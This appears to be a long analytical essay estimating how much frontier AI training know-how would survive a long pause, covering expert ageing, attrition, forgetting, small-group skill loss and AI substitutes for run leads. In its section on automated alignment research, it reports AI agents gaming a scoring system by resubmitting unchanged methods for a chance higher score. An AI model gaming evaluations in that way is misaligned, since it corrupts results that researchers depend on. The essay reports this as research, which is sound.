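Including K turns the formula's count of people into a number of full-skill equivalents, so 100 people who have each kept half their skill count as 50. This measure is crude, because two people who have both forgotten how to handle a loss spike can't replace one who remembers.

A starting number of 1,000 makes the results easy to scale. It is well above the 50 to 300 run leads who probably exist today.

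### How old are the experts?

No developer seems to have published the ages of the people who work on its training runs, but a median in the early thirties is a reasonable guess. Someone who starts university at 18 and goes straight on to a doctorate finishes at about 28, and would be in their early thirties after a few years in industry. The field has also grown so fast that many of its staff must have joined recently.

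But recent arrivals aren't necessarily young. At large listed technology companies, the share of staff aged 21 to 25 fell from 15 per cent in January 2023 to 6.8 per cent in August 2025, according to Pave pay data reported in Fortune (2026). People who lead training runs are probably older than their colleagues, because they need experience of earlier runs.

The model uses five equal groups, aged 27, 30, 33, 37 and 45 at the start, so the median age is 33 and the average is just over 34. The average age at Los Alamos was 49.4 in 2015, according to *Los Alamos National Laboratory Human and Intellectual Capital for Sustaining Nuclear Deterrence* (McAlpine, 2015). An AI cohort with no recruits would reach the same average after 15 years.

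### Death and retirement

Death is the easiest factor to estimate. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, give the number of people, out of 100,000 born, who would reach each age at 2024 death rates. Of those who reach 33, 97,630 in all, 95,760 also reach 43. The chance of surviving those ten years is therefore:

95,760 / 97,630 = 98 per cent

The same calculation for all five groups gives an average of 98 per cent alive after ten years, 94 per cent after twenty, 86 per cent after thirty and 45 per cent after fifty.

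A national table may overestimate how many AI experts would die, since highly educated people tend to live longer and death rates may keep falling. Survival can differ a lot between groups. Going by the table, 45 per cent of Americans alive at 35 reach 85, but the figure for Asian Americans is 66 per cent. But most people in computing are men, who tend to die younger. These differences have little effect on the estimates for about the first forty years, because so few people die before their seventies.

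Retirement is harder to predict because people choose when to stop. Fialka expected Los Alamos weapon designers who were then in their mid-fifties to retire within four years, at around 60. Some AI experts have earned enough to stop much earlier. But John Richter was back teaching at Los Alamos at 67, and some engineers who returned to help with the Stinger missile were in their seventies.

The low case therefore assumes that everyone stops working at 60. The middle case uses 67, the age at which younger Americans qualify for full Social Security retirement benefits. The high case uses 75 and assumes that one survivor in ten can still help after that.

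### How many would leave for other work?

Many scientists leave research even when there is money to pay them. Kwiek and Szymula's *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024) followed 142,776 scientists in 38 mostly rich countries who first published in 2000. It counted scientists as having left in the year after their last paper. Its combined figures for men and women show that 70 per cent were still publishing after five years, 52 per cent after ten and 32 per cent after 19.

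These rates could be too high for AI experts, because many of the early leavers were probably doctoral students, while people who lead training runs are already established. Among the scientists who lasted ten years, only about 5 per cent a year left after that. But the rates could also be too low, because scientists who started in 2010 left faster, with 42 per cent still publishing after nine years. When someone stops publishing, that is also weak evidence that they have lost a skill, especially in AI, where companies keep much of their best work secret.

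Company retention figures are even less suitable, because many of those who left have probably joined competitors. The figures are better evidence of how quickly a team breaks up. According to Fortune (2025), the investment firm SignalFire found two-year retention of 80 per cent at Anthropic and 67 per cent at OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that only three of the 14 people who wrote Meta's first Llama paper were still at the company.

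A pause would be more like a loss of funding, and the collapse of Soviet science is the best-documented example. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) reports that federal spending on civilian science fell about fivefold in the 1990s. The number of people working in research and development fell to 57 per cent of its 1990 level by 1994, a loss of 13 per cent a year, and to 45 per cent by 1999, a loss of less than 5 per cent a year. These figures include newcomers, so the share of the original staff who stayed must have been lower.

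Most of the scientists who left changed occupation rather than country. Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that for each scientist who emigrated, ten moved to other parts of the Russian economy. Official numbers understated the loss, because many researchers stayed on an institute's books while spending most of their time on other work. RFE/RL quotes the head of a Moscow laser laboratory as saying that only five of the 20 people in their graduating physics group were still in science, three of them abroad. This is a tiny sample, but 25 per cent is much less than the roughly 53 per cent of physicists in Kwiek and Szymula's study who were still publishing after ten years.

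Small grants kept some Soviet scientists in science. In 1993 a foundation funded by the investor George Soros gave $500, about a year's pay, to any Soviet scientist who applied and had published three qualifying papers since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared scientists who had just met the publication requirement with those who had just missed it. About half of those who missed it were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and the grant raised that share by 40 percentage points. In Moscow, where other jobs and funding were easier to find, the grant had no clear effect on whether scientists stayed in science. AI experts have excellent alternatives, so they would probably respond more like the Moscow scientists, and keeping them would take far more than a small grant.

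None of these studies shows how many leavers would return if somebody asked them to. The model has to assume a number:

R = share still in related work + (share who left × share of leavers who would return)

In the middle and high cases, the share still in related work is 52 per cent after ten years and 32 per cent after twenty, both from Kwiek and Szymula. It is then assumed to be 20 per cent after thirty years and 10 per cent after fifty. A quarter of leavers return in the middle case and half in the high case. In the low case nobody returns, and the share still in related work starts at 40 per cent, a little below the Russian staffing figure.

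### The result for 1,000 run leads

For the first twenty years, the share of skill people keep is based on the low, middle and high assumptions from the evidence on individual forgetting. The later values are guesses that extend those assumptions. Each cell below gives the low, middle and high cases in that order, except for survival, which is the same in all three.

| Factor | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years |
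|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive (A) | 98% | 94% | 86% | 45% |
| Of working age (W) | 100 / 100 / 100% | 81 / 100 / 100% | 21 / 63 / 85% | 0 / 0 / 10% |
| Reachable (R) | 40 / 64 / 76% | 25 / 49 / 66% | 15 / 40 / 60% | 10 / 33 / 55% |
| Skill kept (K) | 20 / 50 / 75% | 10 / 35 / 65% | 5 / 25 / 60% | 5 / 20 / 50% |

For the middle case at thirty years, the calculation is:

people available = 1,000 × 0.86 × 0.63 × 0.40 ≈ 220

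full-skill equivalents = 220 × 0.25 ≈ 54

The full results, still without any newcomers, are:

| Case | Measure | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | People available | 390 | 190 | 28 | 0 |
| Low | Full-skill equivalents | 80 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | People available | 630 | 460 | 220 | 0 |
| Middle | Full-skill equivalents | 310 | 160 | 54 | 0 |
| High | People available | 740 | 620 | 430 | 25 |
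| High | Full-skill equivalents | 560 | 400 | 260 | 13 |

If we start with a more realistic 50 to 300 run leads, between 11 and 65 remain after thirty years in the middle case. If the whole expertise pool of 2,000 to 5,000 people had the same ages and habits, about 430 to 1,100 would remain. The zeros at fifty years are slightly too low, because the youngest people in the model are 77 by then and a few real experts would have started younger.

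Forgetting and career change cause nearly all the loss in the first ten years. In the middle case, forgetting halves the expertise and career change removes about a third of the people, while death removes only 2 per cent. Between the twentieth and thirtieth years, retirement becomes the largest source of new losses in all three cases. In the middle case, it removes 37 per cent of the surviving experts in that decade, and by fifty years it has removed all who remained.

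Death matters most for people who have already retired. They might be unable to run a training job, but they could still explain why an old team made a particular choice. About 45 per cent of the cohort would still be alive after fifty years, and about 17 per cent after sixty.

Multiplying the four factors treats them as independent, which they aren't. Suppose half the experts stay in related work and keep 75 per cent of their skill, while the other half leave for good and keep 20 per cent. The average skill kept is 47.5 per cent, so multiplying the averages gives:

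0.5 × 47.5% ≈ 24 per cent of the original expertise

But the people who stayed are also the ones who remember most, so the correct figure is 0.5 × 75%, or 37.5 per cent. This suggests the model's results are somewhat low. They could instead be too high if the best people left first. Dezhina and Graham say that the earliest scientists to emigrate, around 1990, were mostly an internationally known elite.

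### Checking the model against weapon designers

The low case is partly based on Russia's figures, so they can't be used to test it. The American weapon designers are a better check, at least for retirement, because their laboratories kept their funding.

Suppose the 50 or so designers with test experience around 2000 had the same mix of ages as those at Los Alamos, where half were in their mid-fifties and one of the youngest was 43. Twelve years later, the older half would have been about 67 and the rest between 55 and their mid-sixties. Under the model, the older half would have left and between a handful and 25 of the younger half would have remained, depending on whether they stopped working at 60 or 67. Brannen reported an official count in the low to mid-teens, which dates from 2013 at the latest.

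So the model gets retirement roughly right, though a range that wide is not hard to hit. McAlpine's figures show that the answer also depends on who counts as an expert. In 2015, 40 per cent of Los Alamos staff in three critical jobs (weapon designers, programmers and systems engineers) had more than 26 years of relevant experience. Testing had stopped only 23 years earlier, so many people who had worked during the testing years were evidently still there, though very few of them had designed and tested a weapon. The number of people who had helped with a frontier run would probably also fall more slowly than the number who had led one.

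### What newcomers would add

A profession can outlast its original members if it keeps recruiting. Russia had 992,000 researchers in 1990 and 348,000 in 2019, according to The Moscow Times (2021). Someone who was 40 in 1990 would have been 69 by 2019, so most of those 348,000 must have joined after the collapse began. The Gaidar Institute's *Irina Dezhina Explains the Reasons for a Reduction* lists the sources of new staff as graduates, postgraduates, people arriving from abroad and specialists returning after a career break.

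During an AI pause, people could still learn much of the work of building frontier AI at university, or by training small models, designing chips or running supercomputers, unless the rules forbade it. Nuclear weapon laboratories similarly recruit from neighbouring fields. McAlpine notes that no American university awards a doctorate in nuclear weapon design, so Los Alamos hires people with new doctorates in physics and similar subjects and trains them for years. *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs* (Ambrose, 2024) describes a recent surge of hiring at the laboratories, long after most of the designers who had seen nuclear tests were due to retire.

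Suppose that *a* people a year learn to train models at whatever scale the pause allows, and that 6 per cent of them leave each year, which is close to the average rate over the first ten years in Kwiek and Szymula's study. After t years the number of newcomers is:

newcomers = a × (1 − 0.94^t) / 0.06

After thirty years, the number of experts is about 14 times the yearly intake. It then levels off at a little under 17 times the intake, because by then about as many people leave each year as join.

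In the table below, a newcomer who has never worked on a frontier run counts as a quarter of a run lead, the same as a veteran after thirty years away in the middle case. This is an assumption, and it could be too low for someone who has just trained a medium-sized model.

| Newcomers per year | Newcomers after 30 years | Their full-skill equivalents | Total with the 54 from veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
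| 0 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| 10 | 140 | 35 | 89 |
| 50 | 700 | 180 | 230 |

About 15 newcomers a year would be enough to match what the original 1,000 run leads could still contribute after thirty years. After fifty years, almost all the remaining experts would be newcomers. Ten newcomers a year would provide about 150 people, even if each retired after a 35-year career.

These intakes are small for a field of this size. Fifty people a year is equal to 0.2 per cent of the number of people with papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

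But the supply of newcomers would probably shrink just as the veterans were leaving. In Russia, the share of researchers aged 30 to 39 fell from 24 to 18 per cent between 1994 and 1998, according to Dezhina and Graham. Young people can also change their plans quickly. *Before the Exodus?* surveyed 916 American doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine shortly after major changes to science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. These are intentions, and many may stay after all. Still, students might well avoid a subject whose most interesting work was illegal.

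### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the middle case at thirty years, with 54 full-skill equivalents, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Result at 30 years |
|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 60 |
| Everyone is five years older at the start | 35 |
| Everyone stops at 60, or most continue until 75 | 18 or 72 |
| 15% or 60% of working-age survivors are reachable | 20 or 81 |
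| People keep 5% or 60% of their skill | 11 or 130 |
| 10 or 50 newcomers a year | 89 or 230 |

If nobody died, only six more experts would be left. Forgetting matters far more, and an intake of 50 newcomers a year would matter more than any change to the veterans shown in the table. For a ten-year pause, forgetting is again the largest uncertainty. Changing that assumption alone moves the middle result from 310 to between about 125 and 470, while changing how many people are reachable moves it to between about 200 and 370.

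The inputs that matter most to the model tend to have the worst data. Death rates are known precisely but hardly affect the result. Large studies have measured how many scientists leave research, but not how many AI experts would leave under a ban. There are no good data on the other inputs: the ages of people who work on frontier runs, the share of leavers who would return, how much skill they would keep after decades away, and how a newcomer trained only on small models would compare with a run lead. Developers already know their employees' ages and could publish them. They could also ask former staff whether they would come back, though people are not very good at predicting what they will want in thirty years.

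## How few experts are enough to keep the know-how alive?

A few dozen experienced people could probably direct a frontier training run today if they had a working cluster, good software and other engineers to support them. Keeping the know-how alive for decades would take more people, because some would leave and a small team has nobody to spare. By a rough calculation, about 400 people, spread evenly across the specialisms, would probably be enough to keep every specialism alive for thirty years without newcomers. Anthropologists have a theory of how small groups lose skills, but the evidence for it is mixed and it fits only part of the work in AI.

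### The smallest team that can do the work

In June 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that one or two dozen elite researchers were enough to make meaningful advances in AI, according to Çıtak's *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs* (2026). He was talking about Biohub, a nonprofit that combines AI with biology. Biohub competes with much richer laboratories for researchers, so he had an obvious reason to stress how much a small team can do.

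Meta has followed similar advice. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, told Zuckerberg in 2025 that "you don't need a lot of people" if they are good enough. That September, Fortune (2025) reported that TBD Lab, Meta's elite research group, had about 50 members. Zuckerberg compared the group to a boat on which everyone has to pull their weight.

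But the small team relies on a large staff and a great deal of computing power. A month earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that Wang was overseeing thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers. Meta expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, and *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) puts the company's AI infrastructure at over five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Even Zuckerberg said in the Biohub interview that every laboratory probably felt short of computing power.

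Zuckerberg's figure is plausible as a count of the people who make the main research decisions, but too low as a count of everyone a frontier run needs. The credits for GPT-4's main run list 42 people, and even the smaller K2-Horizon project had 13 people in its core pretraining team. If a pause also scattered the outside suppliers and software developers that such teams rely on, the minimum team would be larger, because its members would have to do some of that work themselves.

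### A model of how small groups lose skills

A team that can do the work today may still be too small to pass on its skills. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose everyone in a village learns to make fishing nets by copying the best net-maker. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of those. A large village has more chances to produce a better copy, while in a small one skill may decline a little with each generation.

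Let N be the number of learners, *a* the amount by which a typical copy falls short of the original, and *b* a measure of how widely the copies vary. Henrich assumes a lopsided distribution in which a few copies are much better than the rest. Two results follow from it:

lead of the best person over the average = b × ln N

average shortfall of a copy = a − 0.577b

The next generation starts from the best person's level and loses the shortfall, so:

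change in average skill = b × ln N − (a − 0.577b) = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this change is zero:

break-even N = e^(a/b − 0.577)

Suppose a typical copy loses 70 marks (*a*) and *b* is 10 marks, so a/b is 7. The break-even number is then e^6.423, or about 616 people. Average skill rises by about 5 marks a generation with 1,000 learners and falls by about 7 with 300.

The number of experts needed rises steeply with *a*/*b*, from 83 when the ratio is 5 to about 4,550 when it is 9. Nobody seems to have measured *a* or *b* for AI engineers, so we can't use the model to judge whether today's 50 to 300 run leads are too few.

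The model suggests that secrecy matters, because N counts only people who learn from one another. If 15 companies had 60 specialists each and shared nothing, N would be 60. If all the specialists learned from one another, N would be 900, and the change in average skill per generation would be 2.7b higher. Real companies are somewhere in between, since they guard their methods but hire each other's staff.

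### Did it happen in Tasmania?

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmania had such simple technology when Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. It had around 4,000 people. Henrich counts only 800 to 1,000 of them as learners of any one skill, because he leaves out children and older people, and because men and women did different work. The Tasmanians' toolkit had only about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

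Henrich argues that the Tasmanians lost bone tools, warm clothing and perhaps fishing, but slightly improved their stone tools. The model allows for both trends because each skill has its own *a* and *b*, so a group can be too small to maintain a difficult skill but large enough to improve an easy one. Henrich thinks climate is a poor explanation for the losses, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar or harsher climate and made nets, bows and bone-tipped arrows. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had kept in touch with their neighbours.

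Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the facts and the model. They say bone points are the only objects the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to produce by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept producing things that were harder to make, including woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes.

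Vaesen and colleagues also object that the result depends on whom people copy. In simulations, population size made no difference when learners copied the most common behaviour or learned only from a parent. Research on small societies suggests that children learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had considered the case where people learn sometimes from a parent and sometimes from the best practitioner. Skill then changes more slowly, but the break-even number stays the same. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people in these societies sought out the best practitioner at all.

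Comparisons between societies don't give the theory much support either. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, and only two of them found that larger groups had more complex technology. Both covered food-producing societies rather than hunter-gatherers, and neither accounted for specialisation, which could explain the result.

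Dwight Read has criticised the model for almost as long as it has existed, and Henrich replied to one of his articles in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006). A 2019 review, *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, argues that the model works only if the best people have implausibly high skill. Overall, Tasmania looks like weak evidence that a population of a few thousand will lose difficult skills.

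### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Laboratory experiments give the theory more support. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex's team put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Over 15 rounds, the students tried to make a better arrowhead or fishing net on a computer, and the groups of 8 and 16 made the best ones. But *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and found that larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the result depends on whether the analysis compares individuals or whole groups.

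In a 2014 experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues, learners who could copy five people from the previous generation did markedly better at tasks such as tying complex knots than learners who could copy only one, according to the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines*. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi, 2014) reports a similar result with jigsaw puzzles. The number of pieces solved rose over the generations when each person saw three half-finished puzzles from the previous generation, but not when they saw only one.

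*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite with paper planes. In the experiment, 543 students folded planes, most of them after looking at planes from the previous generation. When each student saw one earlier plane, the eighth generation's planes flew 1.2 metres further than the first's. When students saw two or four, they copied less accurately and the planes did not clearly improve.

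Fay and colleagues suggest that the extra planes overloaded people's memories. In the Derex and Muthukrishna experiments, learners could see who had scored best and ignore everyone else, but the plane-folders had to look at every design. A larger group therefore seems to help mainly when learners can tell whom to copy.

### How well the model fits AI

Learners in Henrich's model have no manuals or stored code. An engineer can copy a file exactly, so for training software and settings *a* is close to zero and one surviving copy is enough. Good written instructions should also make *a* smaller, and trial and error can too. If *a* falls below 0.577b, the average learner does better than the person they copied, and no group is too small to keep the skill alive. So the model applies only to the tacit part of the work, such as judging which loss spikes are dangerous.

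One of the objections about Tasmania is weaker for that part, because AI companies clearly look for the best people to learn from and pay them enormous salaries. But a pause would make those people harder to identify. Today researchers soon learn from a training run whose diagnosis was right. During a long halt, newcomers might instead copy whoever was most senior or most confident. Small runs would help, except with problems that appear only at full scale.

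A small group can also compensate for its size through practice and specialisation. Vaesen and colleagues point out that people who lose their best teachers can spend more time practising, and that specialisation can support complex skills even though fewer people learn each one. A laboratory of 50 specialists who train models every month might well preserve more know-how than 1,000 people who only read about training them.

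A different model supports this. Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues (2025), in *Use it or lose it*, asked whether a group of Neanderthals could have forgotten how to light campfires from wildfires. In their model, the number of experts shrinks steadily while nobody uses the skill, returns to its maximum after each use, and the skill disappears for good if the number drops below one. The longest gap that the skill can survive is:

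longest gap = forgetting time × ln(number of experts)

The forgetting time is how long it takes for the number of experts to fall to about 37 per cent of its maximum. With 43 experts and a forgetting time of 4 years, the skill survives about 15 years without use. Doubling the number of experts to 86 adds less than 3 years, but doubling the forgetting time adds 15.

Arinyo i Prats and colleagues found that the number of experts, which they varied from 3 to 60, mattered less than anything else they tested. Irregular use did the most damage. In one set of simulations with an average of four years between fires, 14 experts were probably enough when the gaps were fairly irregular, but the group needed 60 when the gaps were twice as irregular.

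The numbers don't transfer to AI, because the modelled Neanderthals had no records, couldn't reinvent the skill and regained all their experts after a single fire. Still, the model gives good reason to think that regular practice on permitted runs would protect skills better than a longer list of people who once did the work.

### Losing a rare specialism by chance

A group can also lose a skill because the few people who have it happen to die or leave. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) lists such chance losses alongside imperfect copying as a reason why small populations lose complex technology. Arinyo i Prats and colleagues describe this happening to the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. When European explorers met them in the mid-19th century, the Inuit remembered kayaks and bows but no longer knew how to make them. They said an epidemic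 in the 1820s had killed their elders, the most knowledgeable members of the group.

The risk is easy to calculate if people leave independently of one another:

chance that nobody is left = (share of people no longer available)^(number who had the skill)

In the middle case, if no newcomers join during a pause, about 37 per cent of the AI experts present at its start are no longer available after ten years, and 78 per cent after thirty. If five people understand one part of the work, the chance that all five are unavailable after thirty years is 0.78^5, or 29 per cent. A frontier run needs many such specialisms. The table uses 20, which is only a guess.

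| People per specialism | Chance of losing a given specialism after 10 years | After 30 years | Chance of losing at least one of 20 after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 47% | 65% | Almost certain |
| 5 | 0.7% | 29% | 13% | Almost certain |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 8% | 0.1% | 82% |
| 20 | Negligible | 0.7% | Negligible | 13% |

Twenty people in each of 20 specialisms would make 400. That is fewer than the 500 to 1,500 who probably work on main runs today, but the current workforce is unlikely to be spread so evenly. Some specialisms may have hundreds of people and others only three or four.

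The risk is higher than the table shows if people with the same skill tend to leave together. Colleagues of similar age retire at about the same time, and a company that closes a team may push its only experts in one area into other work. Some of the people counted as available may also not be fully skilled.

The loss of a specialism might not be permanent, though. Henrich doubts that bad luck alone explains Tasmania's loss of tools, because people could have reinvented them. AI engineers would also have archives to study, so losing a specialism would probably delay a restart rather than prevent it.

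Cross-training would reduce the number of people needed. If everyone learned four of the 20 specialisms, 100 people could provide 20 experts in each. But each departure would then weaken four specialisms.

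## Can AI systems replace the human experts?

Counting people may understate how much expertise would survive a pause, because some of it is now in AI models. A company can copy a saved model as often as it likes, and it keeps that expertise even as its staff age, retire or change careers. As of late 2026, models write most of the code at Anthropic and Google, and they can invent and test ways to fix known faults in other models. They are much less convincing at judging which research is worth doing, and no developer seems to have reported a frontier training run without people in charge.

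In a restart, existing models could probably do much of the work of ordinary engineers, but they probably couldn't replace run leads. If people relied on them heavily during the pause, fewer might learn to do the work unaided.

### What a stored model contains

A frontier model is trained on much of what has been published about training language models, including papers, manuals and code. Engineers restarting the work after a thirty-year gap could ask it why a loss spike keeps returning, have it write software to split a model across chips, and use it to teach newcomers. A saved copy would be as good at this as when it was first saved, provided the engineers still had chips and software that could run it.

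A stored model usually lacks unpublished company records and information about anything that happened after its developer gathered the training data, which normally includes its own training run. The last frontier model before a pause would therefore contain little about how its developers built it or which faults they had to fix. The company's logs would contain those details, so it would make sense to store the logs with the model and let the model search them.

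The Brookings commentary *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that AI would be largely useless in a brand-new programming language until people had written enough code in it. That is probably too pessimistic, since current models can read a manual and test their own code. But engineers might have to restart AI development on unfamiliar chips, and a stored model's training data would contain no examples of what goes wrong on them.

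Models can also lose track of their own work. In a long session, the software makes room by replacing older material with a summary. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, says that each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. To compensate, OpenAI lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work. An experienced run lead remembers failed fixes from years ago, but a stored model would remember them only if somebody kept the notes.

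Models can pick up some tacit knowledge. Brookings describes a study of 5,000 customer-service agents in which AI help raised the productivity of novices by 34 per cent and hardly changed that of the most experienced. The researchers attributed this to the AI having learned what the best agents did and passed it on. But frontier training runs are much rarer than customer-service calls, so a model has far fewer examples to learn from.

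### How much of the coding AI does

Claude writes 90 per cent of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75 per cent in April 2026, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and that its engineers still had to approve that code.

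The amount of code engineers ship is a poor measure of progress. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the gain in productivity was unclear. For the third quarter, the figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a machine-written summary of the filing. Unless Anthropic measured the two quarters differently, its engineers' code output grew more than fivefold in three months. Their useful work is unlikely to have grown nearly as fast.

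People still have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If writing code is half of an engineer's job and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.9 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the speed.

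AI's role looks smaller on broader measures. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure depends on what counts as leading, but it is far below 90 per cent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

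Results on technical tests are mixed too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74 per cent on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, and 58 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks done through a computer's command line. The model scored 41 per cent on OpenAI's own data-science tasks, which are probably closer than the other two tests to the work of preparing data for a training run.

### Research that a test can score

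Models do best when they can test whether an idea worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, invented claims and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem. An agent read the existing research, proposed a method and wrote it up. Once an automated monitor had approved its code, it trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on several tests:

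share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Each agent then started a new session with a file of what it had already tried. The agents also shared their results, and they continued until they stopped improving or reached 48 hours.

The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. The researchers covered seven problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

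The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the human results were easy to beat. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts in which agents cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance.

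Even so, the agents were useful. Starting them from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that they needed little guidance on this kind of problem. A restarting team could use similar agents for the small experiments before a large run. Deciding whether a result from 30 minutes on one chip will hold for a model trained on thousands is a different kind of problem, because only the expensive run can fully test it.

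### Judging plans without a test

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a good research plan before anyone has tried it. The test used 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, experienced researchers had clearly preferred one proposal. Other researchers agreed with that choice an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance.

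With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so even Fable 5's result might be luck. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web. Even the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before discussing the proposals.

Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions, so Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly here despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so the gap may not close automatically as models improve at other things.

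Judgement of this kind matters a great deal when each experiment is expensive, because a run lead who approves a bad plan can waste months of work by thousands of chips. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fundamental bottleneck in judging whether a research idea is viable before committing time and computing power to it, and measures this judgement with a test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals.

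An AI system's plan for a training run could also look convincing yet contain serious errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen with AI-generated safety research, and that both people and AI agents could miss the errors. Having a thousand copies of one model check the plan would be a poor safeguard, since they would probably miss the same errors. Training would expose some errors, but not always quickly, as Hugging Face found with the faulty SmolLM3 run.

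### Can AI run a large training job?

There is little direct evidence on whether AI systems can replace the human experts. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, its largest run so far. OpenAI said it was the company's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. "Supervising" could mean watching for faults in the main run or grading the model's answers in post-training. Only watching for faults would resemble a run lead's work.

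OpenAI's models have also been improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. The loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022, but from about February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. AI help might explain some of the speedup, but so might larger training runs, better data or new methods.

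Companies may also choose to keep people in charge. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, because they are still unsure how to align it.

Even partial automation could make a small pool of experts go much further. If models do a share m of the work, then:

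people needed = original team × (1 − m)

To illustrate, if models did half the work of the 42 people on GPT-4's main training run, 21 people would be enough, and if they did three-quarters, 10 or 11 would. In the middle case for a thirty-year pause, between 11 and 65 of the people who lead training runs today would still be available, so one restarting company might be able to assemble such a team. But these people would have forgotten much of their skill, and they would be left with the work that models do worst.

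### What people stop learning

If a model does a junior engineer's work, the company has less reason to hire one, and fewer people learn the job. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, built an economic model of this problem in which each person spends 20 years as a novice and 20 as an expert. Novices accept low pay for routine work because it lets them watch experts and copy the best one they meet, though they may also have good ideas of their own. If machines do more of the routine work, novices meet fewer experts and tend to become less skilled experts themselves. In the model, employers automate more of this work than is good for society.

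Ide estimates how much this would slow the growth of income per person in the United States, in percentage points a year:

lost growth = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

- **g** is the growth rate before automation, 2 per cent a year.
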